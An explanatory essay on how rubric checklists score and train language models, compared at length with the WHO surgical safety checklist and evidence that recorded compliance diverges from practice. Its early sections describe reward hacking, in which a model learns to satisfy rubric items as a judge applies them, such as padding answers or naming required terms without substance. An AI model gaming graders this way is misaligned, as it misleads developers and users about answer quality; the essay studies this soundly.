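# When checklists of criteria reward compliance without substance in AI evaluation

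## How a list of criteria becomes a score

A rubric is a set of criteria for scoring a piece of work. Teachers use rubrics to mark essays and projects, and AI developers have adopted them to grade language models' answers, because many questions have no answer key. A program can check the solution to an equation or run code against tests, but not judge whether a reply to a worried parent is accurate and leaves out nothing important. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on how developers train models, presents rubrics as a way to get "nearly-verifiable criteria" for such questions. A grader can settle a narrow point, such as whether the answer names a drug's main side effect, even when nobody can verify the whole answer mechanically.

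Grading starts from a prompt (the user's question), an answer to it, and a rubric, which often covers that one prompt and no other. Each entry in the rubric is a criterion, one requirement that the answer either meets or fails, and it usually carries a weight for its importance. A judge, in most cases another language model, reads the prompt and the answer and returns a yes or a no on each criterion. A formula then turns the verdicts into a single number, a step that researchers call aggregation. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use the plainest formula, a weighted average:

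R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

R is the score, n is the number of criteria, and wₖ is the weight of criterion k. The verdict sₖ is 1 if the judge finds criterion k met and 0 if not. The denominator is the most that any answer could earn. Dividing by it keeps R between 0 and 1, so that scores from a seven-item rubric and a twenty-item rubric are on the same scale.

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot whether a child with a cold needs antibiotics. Gunjal and colleagues give a weight of 1.0 to criteria they label essential, 0.7 to important ones and 0.3 to optional ones, and a small rubric with those weights might look like this:

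| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Names warning signs that call for a doctor | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses plain language | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |

The answer earns 1.3 of a possible 2.0 points, so R = 0.65. An answer that recommended antibiotics but used plain language and included the warning signs would still score 0.50.

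Educators would call this list a checklist. Brookhart's *Appropriate Criteria* (2018) reserves the word "rubric" for lists that also describe several levels of performance on each criterion, from poor to excellent. AI researchers use the word more loosely. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of the field by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), counts yes/no lists as rubrics too. It calls them "atomic" because each item is used to check only whether the answer does something, not how well.

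The distinction between analytic and holistic scoring matters more. An analytic judge considers each criterion separately, and a formula combines the verdicts. A holistic judge gives one overall judgment of the answer, such as a rating from 1 to 10, though it may still see the list of criteria. Gunjal and colleagues tried this alongside their weighted average, giving the judge the criteria with their labels and asking for one rating. Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Prosa*, a benchmark of Brazilian Portuguese chats, between a judge that returns a verdict for every item and one that uses the items as guidance and returns a number. In analytic scoring, the formula does the weighing, so anyone can inspect it and it stays the same for every answer. A holistic judge does the weighing itself. It can let one dangerous sentence outweigh everything else,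 or be swayed by something irrelevant, and in both cases it leaves little trace of how it reached the rating.

### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench, a test of how well models handle health questions, applies analytic scoring on a large scale. It consists of 5,000 conversations, each ending with a user message that the tested model must answer. *Dissecting HealthBench* (Liu and Liu, 2025) reports that 262 physicians across 60 countries developed the 48,562 criteria. Most of the conversations are synthetic, and 85% are in English. The median conversation has 11 criteria, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark with a different scoring rule.

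Physicians gave each criterion a value between −10 and +10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) quotes a positive and a negative example: an answer gains 7 points if it "states that antibiotics do not treat viral infections" and loses 8 if it recommends a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose. In the 3,474 questions that Agnoli and colleagues could grade, about 30% of the criteria described content to avoid. Each criterion also has a tag for the quality it tests: accuracy, completeness, communication, awareness of context, or following instructions. Most criteria are specific to one conversation, but 34 "consensus criteria" recur across thousands.

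The scoring rule differs a little from the weighted average above. In the protocol that *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes, the judge rules on each criterion independently. An answer's score is the sum of the points for all criteria met, including negative points, divided by the sum of the positive points alone, so it can be below zero. A model's score is the average over all conversations, clipped to between 0 and 1.

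*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, in which Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) evaluate their own company's medical assistant, includes a case that shows how the score is calculated. A clinician writes that a patient with hemophilia is bleeding into a joint and has falling blood pressure despite treatment. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the clinician within the first sentence or two to call for help, 7 for mentioning fluid resuscitation and 8 for specific doses of clotting factor. It deducts 10 for failing to direct the clinician to emergency help. The assistant's answer mentioned fluids but nothing else on the list, so it earned 7 points and lost 10. Its total was −3 out of a possible 25, a score of −0.12.

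*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) instead converts each penalty into points that an answer earns by avoiding the fault, and also adds those points to the maximum score. With the same verdicts, the hemophilia answer would earn 7 points out of 35, or 0.20. The average also depends on when scores are clipped. Ravichandran and colleagues clip each answer's score at zero before averaging, while the protocol in *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning* clips only the average. If the assistant's next answer scored 0.60, the two answers would average 0.30 under the first method and 0.24 under the second. None of these choices is wrong, but readers can tell little from a rubric score without knowing which ones its users made.

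HealthBench's judge is OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which OpenAI compared with physicians before relying on it. The comparison data contain 60,896 physician verdicts on 29,511 cases, most of which two physicians graded. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases, mostly over answers that were neither plainly good nor plainly bad. Agnoli and colleagues repeated OpenAI's check on 3,000 of the physicians' verdicts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4.1's agreement with the physicians was 0.707, and the physicians' agreement with one another was 0.681. So the judge agrees with physicians about as much as another physician would. That is reassuring for comparisons between models, but it is weaker evidence about how well the judge grades answers from a model trained against its verdicts.

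### Measuring a model and training it

A rubric score has two uses, the older of which is measurement. Agnoli and colleagues entered HealthBench questions into Google and graded the AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that appear above the search results. The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points. The separate criteria were more informative than the total. The overviews earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy but only 21.6% of those for completeness, and where physicians had anticipated a specific false or harmful claim, 22.2% of the overviews contained it. In a study like this, the answers are written before grading starts, so the grades don't affect them.

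Training is the newer use. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same prompt, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the kinds of answer with high rewards more likely. Gunjal and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, write 16 answers to each of about 20,000 medical prompts, and had GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model, judge them. Having physicians write that many rubrics would have been too expensive, so a language model wrote them from reference answers, with 7 to 20 criteria each.

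With sixteen answers per prompt and 7 to 20 separate verdicts per answer, a single pass through the prompts requires between 2.2 and 6.4 million verdicts. Developers therefore tend to choose a cheap judge, and they rarely study the choice. *Judging the Judges* (2026) observes that researchers in this area treat the training judge as a fixed implementation detail and usually use one model.

Grading errors also matter far more in training than in measurement. Suppose a judge wrongly credits one criterion in 5% of the answers that fail it. This is tolerable in measurement, because it raises most models' scores by a similar, small amount. But if training samples 16 answers that all fail the criterion, the chance that at least one gets credit is about 56%, assuming the errors are independent. That answer gets a higher reward than the equally bad ones, and the algorithm reinforces whatever caused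 the error, so the judge makes it more often in the next round. Training also amplifies faults in the rubric itself. If no criterion penalizes padding, and longer answers happen to meet more criteria, the answers will get longer. As Mahmoud and colleagues put it, training optimizes the model to pass the rubric as a particular judge applies it, and the rubric only approximates what its writers wanted.

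Reward hacking occurs when a model's training score rises while the model moves away from what the score was meant to measure. It is a special case of Goodhart's law, which says that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. A model can get better at the task and better at fooling the judge in the same run, so *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes too far in claiming that reward hacking arises whenever training optimizes an imperfect proxy, if that means every gain is suspect. Uneven progress across criteria doesn't prove hacking either. In a small training run with 402 prompts reported in *Autorubric* (2026), criteria about style, phrasing and format improved the most, while some about content and facts stayed unmet. Training on the score may have pushed the model toward appearances, but headings are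 also easier to learn than facts, and the criteria were sorted into types using keywords.

### Lists that remind and lists that score

The philosopher Michael Scriven worked out much of the logic of lists of criteria before anyone applied them to language models. In *Rethinking Evaluation Methodology* (2010), he separates "recipes" from "decathlons". A recipe is a set of instructions for the person doing the work. Scriven's example is a set of nineteen checks that prevent infections in the operating room. A decathlon is for the person grading the work, who adds up ratings on several dimensions to measure its quality.

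The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist, which also has 19 items, is a recipe. Its purpose, according to WHO (2009), is to reduce errors and improve teamwork and communication during surgery. WHO's manual to the first edition, *Safe surgery*, describes it as a tool for clinicians who want to make their operations safer and "not a regulatory device". In *Does Our Checklist Meet the Goals of the World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist?*, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) asks hospitals that adapt the wording to confirm that someone reads every item aloud, so that the whole team hears it and nobody relies on memory.

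Criteria can also serve as reminders for a language model while it answers. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) describes a training method that lists them in the model's prompt, under headings for points to include and points to avoid.

Reminder lists and scoring lists have to meet different standards. A reminder list can leave out most of what a surgeon does and still be useful, because the surgeon will do the rest anyway and the list catches a few things that people forget. Scriven (2000), in *The Logic and Methodology of Checklists*, insists that a scoring list include every significant criterion, since otherwise something can score well and still be quite inferior on a dimension that the list omits. Overlapping criteria are harmless in a reminder list, but in a scoring list they cause the same merit to be counted twice.

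Scriven also warns against scoring by indicators, the outward signs that tend to accompany quality. A watch's famous brand name is an indicator, whereas keeping accurate time is part of what makes the watch good. Once people learn that an indicator counts in an evaluation, they find ingenious ways to fake it. Many rubric items look more like indicators. Meeting the item "Mentions fluid resuscitation" is a fair sign of a competent answer to the clinician with the bleeding patient, but a model can learn to mention fluids without learning when a patient needs them.

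A hospital turns the same checklist from a reminder into a score when it starts to count completed forms and report the percentage. Staff can then raise the score without doing the checks. Scriven passes on a similar complaint from a pilot, that colleagues ticked off the preflight list without attending to what the items meant and so created serious risks.

A ticked item on a surgical checklist is like a criterion that an AI judge has credited, since each records that something was done. Researchers can check that record by watching a video of the operation, or by giving the same answer and criterion to a stronger judge. Neither check shows whether the work did any good. That requires looking at complications and deaths among the patients, or at the overall quality of the answer, which Mahmoud and colleagues estimate by having strong judges assess answers without seeing the rubric. A score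 can therefore be wrong because the answer didn't meet a credited criterion or because meeting it didn't improve the answer, and a better judge fixes only the first problem.

The comparison between surgical checklists and training rubrics is imperfect. Deaths after surgery can be counted independently of the checklist, but the quality of an answer has to be judged by a fallible person or model. Surgical teams also fill in their own checklists, whereas a model in training does not grade itself. Finally, training can generate sixteen answers to the same prompt and reinforce the one that meets the most criteria. Hospitals have no equivalent process, so the pressure that might separate checklist completion from patient outcomes is much weaker there.

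## What the surgical checklist did for patients

The WHO checklist has three pauses, and at each one members of the surgical team confirm a set of items aloud. Before anesthesia, a nurse and an anesthesia professional confirm the patient's identity, the procedure, its site and the patient's consent. They check that the patient is wearing a working pulse oximeter, a sensor that tracks oxygen in the blood, and that the team knows of any allergies. They also assess the patient's airway and prepare for heavy bleeding if it is likely.

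The second pause comes just before the first incision and involves everyone in the room. Team members introduce themselves by name and role and confirm the patient, site and procedure again. The surgeon, the anesthesia staff and the nurses each describe what could go wrong. They also confirm that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour and that the right scans are on display. Before the patient leaves the room, a nurse reviews the name of the procedure, the counts of needles, sponges and instruments, the labels on specimens and any problems with equipment. The team then discusses what the patient will need in recovery.

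### The eight-hospital pilot

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested the checklist at eight hospitals, in Toronto, New Delhi, Amman, Auckland, Manila, London, Seattle and Ifakara, Tanzania. The study followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterward. Deaths in hospital within 30 days of surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. WHO estimated that worldwide use could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year. Britain's National Health Service began a national program within weeks.

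The researchers also tracked six safety steps: evaluating the airway, using the oximeter, placing enough intravenous lines when they expected heavy bleeding, giving antibiotics on time, confirming the patient and site aloud, and counting sponges. Before the checklist, 34.2% of patients received all six. Afterward 56.7% did, so more than four in ten still missed at least one, and outcomes improved all the same. The results for each hospital, which the paper numbers without naming, show how loosely the two measures moved together:

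| Hospital | All six steps, before → after | Complications, before → after | Relative fall in complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.1% → 94.2% | 11.6% → 7.0% | 40% |
| 2 | 3.6% → 55.3% | 7.8% → 6.3% | 19% |
| 3 | 30.8% → 51.0% | 13.5% → 9.7% | 28% |
| 4 | 67.1% → 63.7% | 7.5% → 5.5% | 27% |
| 5 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 21.4% → 5.5% | 74% |
| 6 | 1.4% → 18.1% | 10.1% → 9.7% | 4% |
| 7 | 46.7% → 92.1% | 12.4% → 8.0% | 35% |
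| 8 | 0.0% → 51.7% | 6.1% → 3.6% | 41% |

Some of this is noise, since the fall in complications was statistically significant at only three hospitals. But the result at Hospital 5 is easy to explain. Its staff almost never did an objective airway evaluation, before or after the checklist was introduced, so no patient got all six steps. They improved sharply on other steps, including sponge counts, confirming the patient and site aloud, and antibiotics. The share of patients who got antibiotics on time rose from 29.8% to 96.2%, and infections at the surgical site fell from 20.5% to 3.6%, enough to account for the whole drop in complications. Timely antibiotics probably caused most of that drop, but an all-or-nothing count of completed steps didn't show that their use had improved.

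The result at Hospital 1 is harder to explain, because its staff were already doing nearly everything the researchers measured, and complications still fell by 40%. The briefings and introductions, which the researchers could not measure, may have helped, or the cause may have been something other than the checklist. The pilot had no comparison group and recorded few deaths, roughly 56 before the checklist and 32 after.

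### Ontario's mandate

A much larger test took place in Ontario, where the health ministry began requiring hospitals in July 2010 to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. Nearly all of them adopted one around that time. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months of surgery before adoption with three months after it at 101 hospitals, covering 109,341 operations before and 106,370 after. Most of the hospitals used a Canadian version of the WHO list.

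After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. The odds ratio for death was 0.91, where 1 would mean no change, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.80 to 1.03. Neither change was statistically significant. Reported use of the checklist across the province never fell below 98% after June 2010, and in the first half of 2013 nearly all of the 97 large community hospitals reported 99% or 100%.

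The pilot's 56.7% and Ontario's 99% measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that completing the checklist is unrelated to benefit. In the pilot, data collectors or clinical teams recorded whether six particular steps had happened for each patient. In Ontario, someone at the hospital, often an operating-room nurse, recorded whether the team had completed the checklist. The comparison does show that a hospital system can report almost complete use without patients' outcomes changing much.

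Urbach and colleagues were right that Ontario didn't reproduce the pilot's large effect, but their data don't rule out a smaller one. The confidence interval excludes anything like the pilot's halving of deaths, but it is compatible with a reduction of up to 20%. If the drop of 0.06 percentage points in the death rate was real and the checklist caused it, about 64 fewer people died in those three months.

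### Trials and comparison groups

*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) came closer to a proper experiment. It used a stepped-wedge design, in which five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals all started using the checklist, a few weeks apart and in random order, so some were using it while others had not yet started. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, and the average hospital stay fell from 7.8 days to 7.0. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, a difference that chance could easily produce in a study of this size.

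The 11.5% figure excludes 820 operations in which the team skipped some or all of the checklist. This is a serious flaw because teams may skip checks when an operation is rushed or already going badly, but it explains little of the improvement, since the rate was 12.4% with those operations included. The change in the mix of patients is a bigger concern, because orthopedic cases made up 32.7% of operations before the checklist and 55.3% of the fully compliant ones after it. The benefit remained after statistical adjustment for specialty, urgency and the patients' health, but that analysis covered only the fully compliant operations. The trial also randomized only five specialties, which makes the evidence weaker than the total of 5,295 operations would suggest.

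A smaller trial at an Indian hospital assigned 700 individual patients to surgery with or without the checklist. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist* (de Jager, McKenna and colleagues, 2016) reports that 5.7% of the patients in the checklist group died, compared with 10% of the others. Total complication rates were 46% and 52%, a difference that was not significant. The surgical teams knew each patient's group, and habits from checklist operations could have carried over to the other operations. If so, the trial would understate the benefit.

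South Carolina invited all of its hospitals to join a voluntary twelve-step program, which included adapting the checklist to the hospital, trying it on a small scale, and having people observe and coach the teams (Harvard Gazette, *South Carolina hospitals see major drop in post-surgical deaths*). Fourteen hospitals, which performed nearly 40% of the state's inpatient surgery, finished the program. Haynes and another group of colleagues compared them with the rest of the state in *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (2017). The death rate after surgery fell from 3.38% to 2.84% at the hospitals that finished and rose from 3.5% to 3.71% at the other 44, according to Mathias (2017). The headline result, a 22% reduction, is the difference between those two trends. The rate at the 14 hospitals alone fell by about 16%.

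The comparison group controls for statewide trends, but less well for differences between hospitals that complete a twelve-step program and those that don't. The hospitals that finished may have had better managers or fewer crises, and may have been improving for other reasons.

*Reducing Surgical Mortality in Scotland by Use of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* (Ramsay, Haynes and colleagues, 2019) followed surgical deaths across Scotland from 2000 to 2014 and estimated that the checklist's introduction brought a relative reduction of 36.6%. Patients admitted without surgery showed no similar improvement, so general improvement in Scottish hospitals is an unlikely explanation. But the checklist was introduced as part of the Scottish Patient Safety Programme, and the study can't separate its effect from those of the program's other changes to surgery.

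Reames, Krell and colleagues (2015), in *A Checklist-Based Intervention to Improve Surgical Outcomes in Michigan*, evaluated Keystone Surgery, another supported program, which combined a checklist with efforts to improve the safety culture of surgical teams. But they found no improvement in infections, complications or deaths at participating hospitals, either over time or relative to hospitals outside the program.

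### What the reviews conclude

Reviewers disagree about whether such different studies should be averaged, and De Jager and colleagues chose not to. Of the 25 studies they reviewed, only four had a comparison group from the same period. Complications fell significantly in 10 of 20 studies and deaths in 4 of 18. Three-quarters of the studies in developing countries found a significant fall in deaths, but none in developed countries did. Counting significant results can understate the checklist's effect, because small studies can easily miss a real change in something as rare as death. Still, De Jager and colleagues suspected that background trends and selective publication of good results explained many of the benefits.

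*The surgical safety checklist and patient outcomes after surgery* (Abbott, Ahmad and colleagues, 2017) pooled 11 studies with 453,292 patients and found that the odds of death were 25% lower with the checklist and the odds of complications 27% lower. The results varied between studies far more than chance would produce, so the average is a poor guide to what any one hospital should expect.

One of the 11 studies was Abbott and colleagues' own, a week-long snapshot of planned surgery at 497 hospitals in 27 countries. Patients whose teams used the checklist had about half the odds of dying but the same odds of complications. This is odd for a tool meant to save lives by preventing complications. It would make more sense if hospitals that use the checklist were also better at rescuing patients after complications, and Abbott and colleagues caution that the result may reflect better care at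 those hospitals. The estimate is also based on few deaths, with only 44 among patients treated without a checklist.

The averages look better for poorer countries. In *Implementation Strategies and the Uptake of the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist*, White, Peven and colleagues (2021) calculated that patients in these countries had a 23% lower risk of death and a 44% lower risk of any complication with the checklist. Most of the studies in their review were observational. Good syntheses remain scarce. *Safety of surgery*, a quality check of meta-analyses on the WHO checklist, found three that qualified in a May 2023 search, partly because others had included different checklists.

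### The dispute over why the results differ

In 2019 the medical journal BMJ published a debate titled *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* David Urbach, who had led the Ontario study, and Justin Dimick, one of the Michigan researchers, argued that it was. Alex Haynes and Atul Gawande, who had led the original pilot, disagreed.

Urbach and Dimick's best argument is about selection. They wrote that studies of whole populations tend to find no effect on deaths, and that the striking results appear when researchers look only at hospitals or patients with completed checklists. Their leading example is South Carolina, and a rough calculation supports them. If the 14 hospitals handled 40% of the state's inpatient surgery throughout, the statewide death rate barely changed, from about 3.45% to 3.36%. They also found the claimed effect implausible, because modern hospitals already required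 most of the steps and nobody had shown that any single step reduces deaths.

Haynes and Gawande replied that whether the checklist works depends on how a hospital introduces it. Hospitals documented it thoroughly but changed little when governments simply required it. Deaths fell where teams had training and time, and in South Carolina they fell most at the hospitals where staff reported the greatest improvement in teamwork. When the South Carolina results came out, Gawande had already said that checklists won't reduce deaths if surgical teams treat them as "just ticking a box" (Medical Xpress, 2017). Haynes and Gawande partly accepted the criticism that their studies merely pick out hospitals capable of improving. They wrote that such hospitals are the most likely to succeed, but that even motivated teams need a tool.

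The two sides disagree less than the title suggests. Urbach and Dimick wanted hospitals to keep using the checklist, for the sake of teamwork and nurses' standing, and objected mainly to the claim that it halves deaths. The remaining question is why the measured effects vary so widely, and some of the usual explanations are better supported than others.

Surgery has been getting safer for years, which makes any before-and-after study look better, but this is a weak explanation for the pilot's improvement because the pilot lasted less than a year and such trends are rarely that fast. In Ontario, any such trend would have made the checklist look better than it was. A more serious problem is that people often work more carefully when they know they are being studied. Haynes and colleagues found the same improvement whether or not an observer was in the operating room. That is only partly reassuring,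 because staff without an observer could still know that their hospital was in the study.

Selective publication probably also matters. In Ontario, complications fell significantly at six of 101 hospitals and rose significantly at three. At the usual threshold for significance, chance alone would produce about five significant changes among that many hospitals. If each hospital had studied itself, the six would have been more likely than the three to submit their results to journals.

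Haynes and Gawande objected that the Ontario study looked too soon, only three months after adoption, though their own pilot started counting in the first week of checklist use. Urbach and colleagues got similar results with longer intervals. O'Leary, Wijeysundera and Crawford (2016), in *Effect of surgical safety checklists on pediatric surgical complications in Ontario*, also found little change when they compared a full year before the mandate with a full year after public reporting began. The complication rate among children was 4.08% before and 4.12% after.

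Their other complaint was that Ontario's figures included many minor outpatient operations, in which hardly anyone dies. About 61% of the operations were outpatient procedures, but the study found no large effect among inpatients or emergency patients either. The inpatient death rate fell from 1.71% to 1.58%, a relative drop of about 8%, similar to the drop for all patients. Among emergency patients, who were at the highest risk, the death rate fell from 4.51% to 4.12%, or about 9%. Neither drop was statistically significant.

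The patients' initial risk explains more when the comparison is between countries. At the pilot's four hospitals in poorer countries, deaths fell from 2.1% to 1.0%. At the four in rich countries, they fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a change that was not statistically significant. A hospital that often gives antibiotics late has more to gain from a reminder than one that rarely does. But complications at the rich-country hospitals also fell by nearly a third, from 10.3% to 7.1%, and Norway is a rich country too. Initial risk therefore doesn't fully explain Ontario's results.

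The remaining explanation is training and support, which Haynes and Gawande favored. It fits South Carolina and Scotland, where hospitals had help. It fits Ontario only loosely, because although the province required no team training, 97 of the 101 hospitals said they had used an educational program or some other special effort to introduce the checklist. Nobody knows how good those programs were. White and colleagues found no link between the methods hospitals used to introduce the checklist and how faithfully staff carried it out, but they had too little data to rule one out. The explanation doesn't fit Michigan, where hospitals had a supported program and saw no benefit.

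*Outcomes of a Coaching-Based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist Program in India* (Semrau, Hirschhorn and colleagues, including Gawande, 2017) reports the BetterBirth trial, which tested coaching directly. The childbirth checklist does for births roughly what the surgical checklist does for operations. The trial randomly assigned half of 120 health facilities in Uttar Pradesh to eight months of coaching in using the checklist and the other half to their usual care, and followed more than 150,000 births.

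The coaching changed what birth attendants did, but deaths and serious complications hardly differed between facilities with and without it. Two months in, observers at a sample of the facilities saw attendants complete 73% of 18 essential practices with coaching and 42% without. In the week after birth, 15.1% of mother-and-baby pairs at the coached facilities had at least one of the trial's outcomes (death of the baby, death of the mother or severe complications in the mother), compared with 15.3% at the others.

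Childbirth in rural India differs greatly from surgery in Ontario, so BetterBirth doesn't settle the argument about the surgical checklist. But it weakens the idea that a checklist will save lives if staff really carry it out. Observers watched the attendants work, so falsely ticked boxes can't explain the result. The gains in practice may have been too small. Or, since a checklist can't provide skills, supplies or access to emergency surgery, the facilities may have lacked what they needed to treat a mother or baby in serious trouble.

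## How a completed checklist can differ from what was done

Ontario's near-perfect completion rates came from the hospitals' own records. A checklist recorded as complete can mean that the team stopped for each of the three pauses (which WHO calls the sign-in, the time-out and the sign-out), that it covered every item, or that everyone in the room listened while it did so. A surgeon can hold a time-out that skips half the items, and a nurse can read out every item to colleagues who are busy putting on gloves.

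Aveling, McCulloch and Dixon-Woods (2013), in *A qualitative study comparing experiences of the surgical safety checklist in hospitals*, distinguish between use, completeness and fidelity. Use means only that the team took out the list, and completeness means that it skipped no items. Fidelity, the strictest standard, means that the team ticked each item only after someone had made the check, at the right time and in communication with the whole team. Hospitals mostly report use or completeness, since anyone can count those from a form.

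### Records against video

In *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) compared the checklist ticks in patients' electronic records with what the team did in the same operations. They reviewed 45 gynecological operations from August to October 2021, all but one of them planned. The operating room, in Copenhagen, had an OR Black Box, which records video, sound and equipment data. The hospital's version of the checklist has 28 items and appears only on a computer screen, and one nurse does all the ticking.

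The researchers counted an item as covered only if somebody said it aloud during the right phase. They counted people as engaged if they had stopped other tasks and were paying attention.

| | Sign-in | Time-out | Sign-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase took place, on video | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Phase took place, in the record | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Items covered, on video | 40% | 47% | 57% |
| Items covered, in the record | 80% | 95% | 92% |
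| People paying attention, on video | 86% | 77% | 66% |

Over the whole checklist, video showed teams covering 47% of the items, while the records showed 89%. On average, 76% of the people present were paying attention. The attention figure for sign-in is probably too high, because people came and went so much during that phase that the researchers measured attention only once, when someone confirmed the patient's identity.

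Some of the gaps between the records and the video are very large. According to the records, team members introduced themselves in 43 of the 45 operations, but the video shows them doing so in only three. Likely blood loss was discussed in 31 operations according to the records, but in two on the video.

But much of the gap consists of work that staff did without confirming it aloud or at the right time. They checked the anesthesia machine and the pulse oximeter but almost never said so aloud, so the researchers marked those items as not covered. They also counted sponges and instruments aloud in every operation, but usually too early for the count to belong to the sign-out. The 47% therefore measures how often the team confirmed an item together at the right moment, and it understates how much of the safety work got done. Timing and speech still matter, because a sponge count that ends well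 before the surgeon closes the wound may not reflect what is inside the patient at closing, and the rest of the team doesn't learn the result of a silent check.

The pattern of ticks suggests that nurses filled in the form by habit. They ticked 12 of the 15 sign-in items in all 31 of one group of operations. In the other 14, they left the items for blood loss, antibiotics, imaging, the anesthesia machine and the risk of the patient inhaling stomach contents blank. Real conversations are unlikely to have divided so neatly. The records also left out some checks that did happen. Every team confirmed the patient's identity at sign-in, but only 39 records show it.

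How closely teams paid attention was a poor guide to how many checklist items they covered, and vice versa. The two were clearly linked only at sign-out, when teams that listened more closely covered more items. The study included only 45 operations in one room, so it could easily have missed a weaker link, and it can't show how large the gap between record and video is elsewhere. Staff had consented to being filmed, which if anything should have made them more careful.

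Rennie, Soenens and colleagues (2026), in *Reported Versus Observed Surgical Safety Checklist Time-Out Adherence in the Hybrid OR*, found almost the same numbers at a Belgian hospital. In 212 procedures on blood vessels, teams reported covering 95.5% of the time-out items, but video showed that they covered 46.8%. The similarity to the Danish time-out figures is partly luck, since the two hospitals' lists had different lengths. The patient's name was the only item for which the video roughly matched the record. Teams started a time-out in 87.7% of the procedures, and the more experienced the surgeon, the less likely the team was to start one or to do it thoroughly.

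*Implementing a surgical checklist* (Levy, Senter and Hawkins, 2012) found poor adherence to individual items at a children's hospital whose records showed 100% completion of the checks before incision. *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist* (Pickering and colleagues, 2013) reports observations of 294 operations at five British hospitals. Teams attempted a time-out in 87.4% of the operations, and about 55% of those time-outs covered all the information. Everyone was present at 77% of the time-outs, and the observers saw active participation at 73%. Teams attempted a sign-out in only 8.8% of operations.

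In a survey, over 90% of responding Colorado hospitals said that they used the surgical safety checklist. Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015), in *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, then had operating-room employees observe 854 operations at ten hospitals without telling the surgical teams, so that being watched would not change the teams' behavior. The teams used the checklist but often left out parts of it. They verified the patient and the procedure in nearly all the operations, but introduced themselves in 30% and discussed expected blood loss in 19%.

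Some hospitals do better. Schwendimann, Blatter and colleagues (2019), in *Adherence to the WHO surgical safety checklist*, found that teams at a university hospital in Basel covered the time-out items almost every time when observers were present, but did much worse on the sign-out. Checklist use is usually weakest at the end of the operation. *Remote assessment of real world surgical safety checklist performance* used recordings of 7,243 operations at seven North American centers and found that teams held a time-out in 98.4% of operations and a closing discussion in 62.3%.

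### How the record comes apart from the act

These studies measure the gap but don't explain it. To look for an explanation, Facey, Baxter and colleagues followed nurses at a large teaching hospital in Ontario between 2017 and 2019 (*Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard*, 2024). They watched 51 operations, 185 hours in all, and asked nurses about the form as they filled it in.

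The province required the hospital to report a percentage, which the health ministry considered in funding decisions but nobody audited. The hospital in turn set a goal of 100% complete charts. It assigned the ticking to the circulating nurse, who works outside the sterile area and keeps the patient's record. A chart with an empty box came back as an error, sometimes weeks later, to whichever nurse had finished it, even though that nurse might not have been in the room for the step in question. By then nobody could remember what had happened, so the nurse ticked yes.

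Ticking a box falsely took a second, while leaving it empty meant extra paperwork and a manager asking why. The form allowed a "no", but many nurses did not regard it as a real option. Checking whether the surgeon had covered an item meant asking, and some surgeons were openly hostile to questions. The researchers never saw a surgeon stop so that the nurse could keep track. Nurses responded by "pre-charting", or ticking every box while they had the record open for some other reason, often before the surgeon had made the first cut. One nurse said that the form had become "really only about having the boxes checked". Nurses agreed that teams never held the closing discussion, although its boxes were always ticked.

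Facey and colleagues call this a moral hazard, economists' term for when people can take risks whose harm falls on someone else. The term fits the surgeons better than the nurses, because surgeons could skip the checklist without consequences, but a nurse who falsified a patient's record was committing professional misconduct.

A study of one hospital can't show how common pre-charting is, and this one took place years after Ontario's outcome data. But staff elsewhere in Canada described similar pressures around the time Ontario introduced its mandate. For *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (2014), Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues interviewed 51 nurses, surgeons and anesthetists from eight provinces in 2011. One surgeon said that nurses tended to mark the checklist complete because a manager would otherwise ask why the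 operation had gone ahead. Another said that the whole list counted as done if the team had done part of it. The interviewees were volunteers, and only 22 of the 607 invited physicians took part, so their accounts show how false records arise but can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

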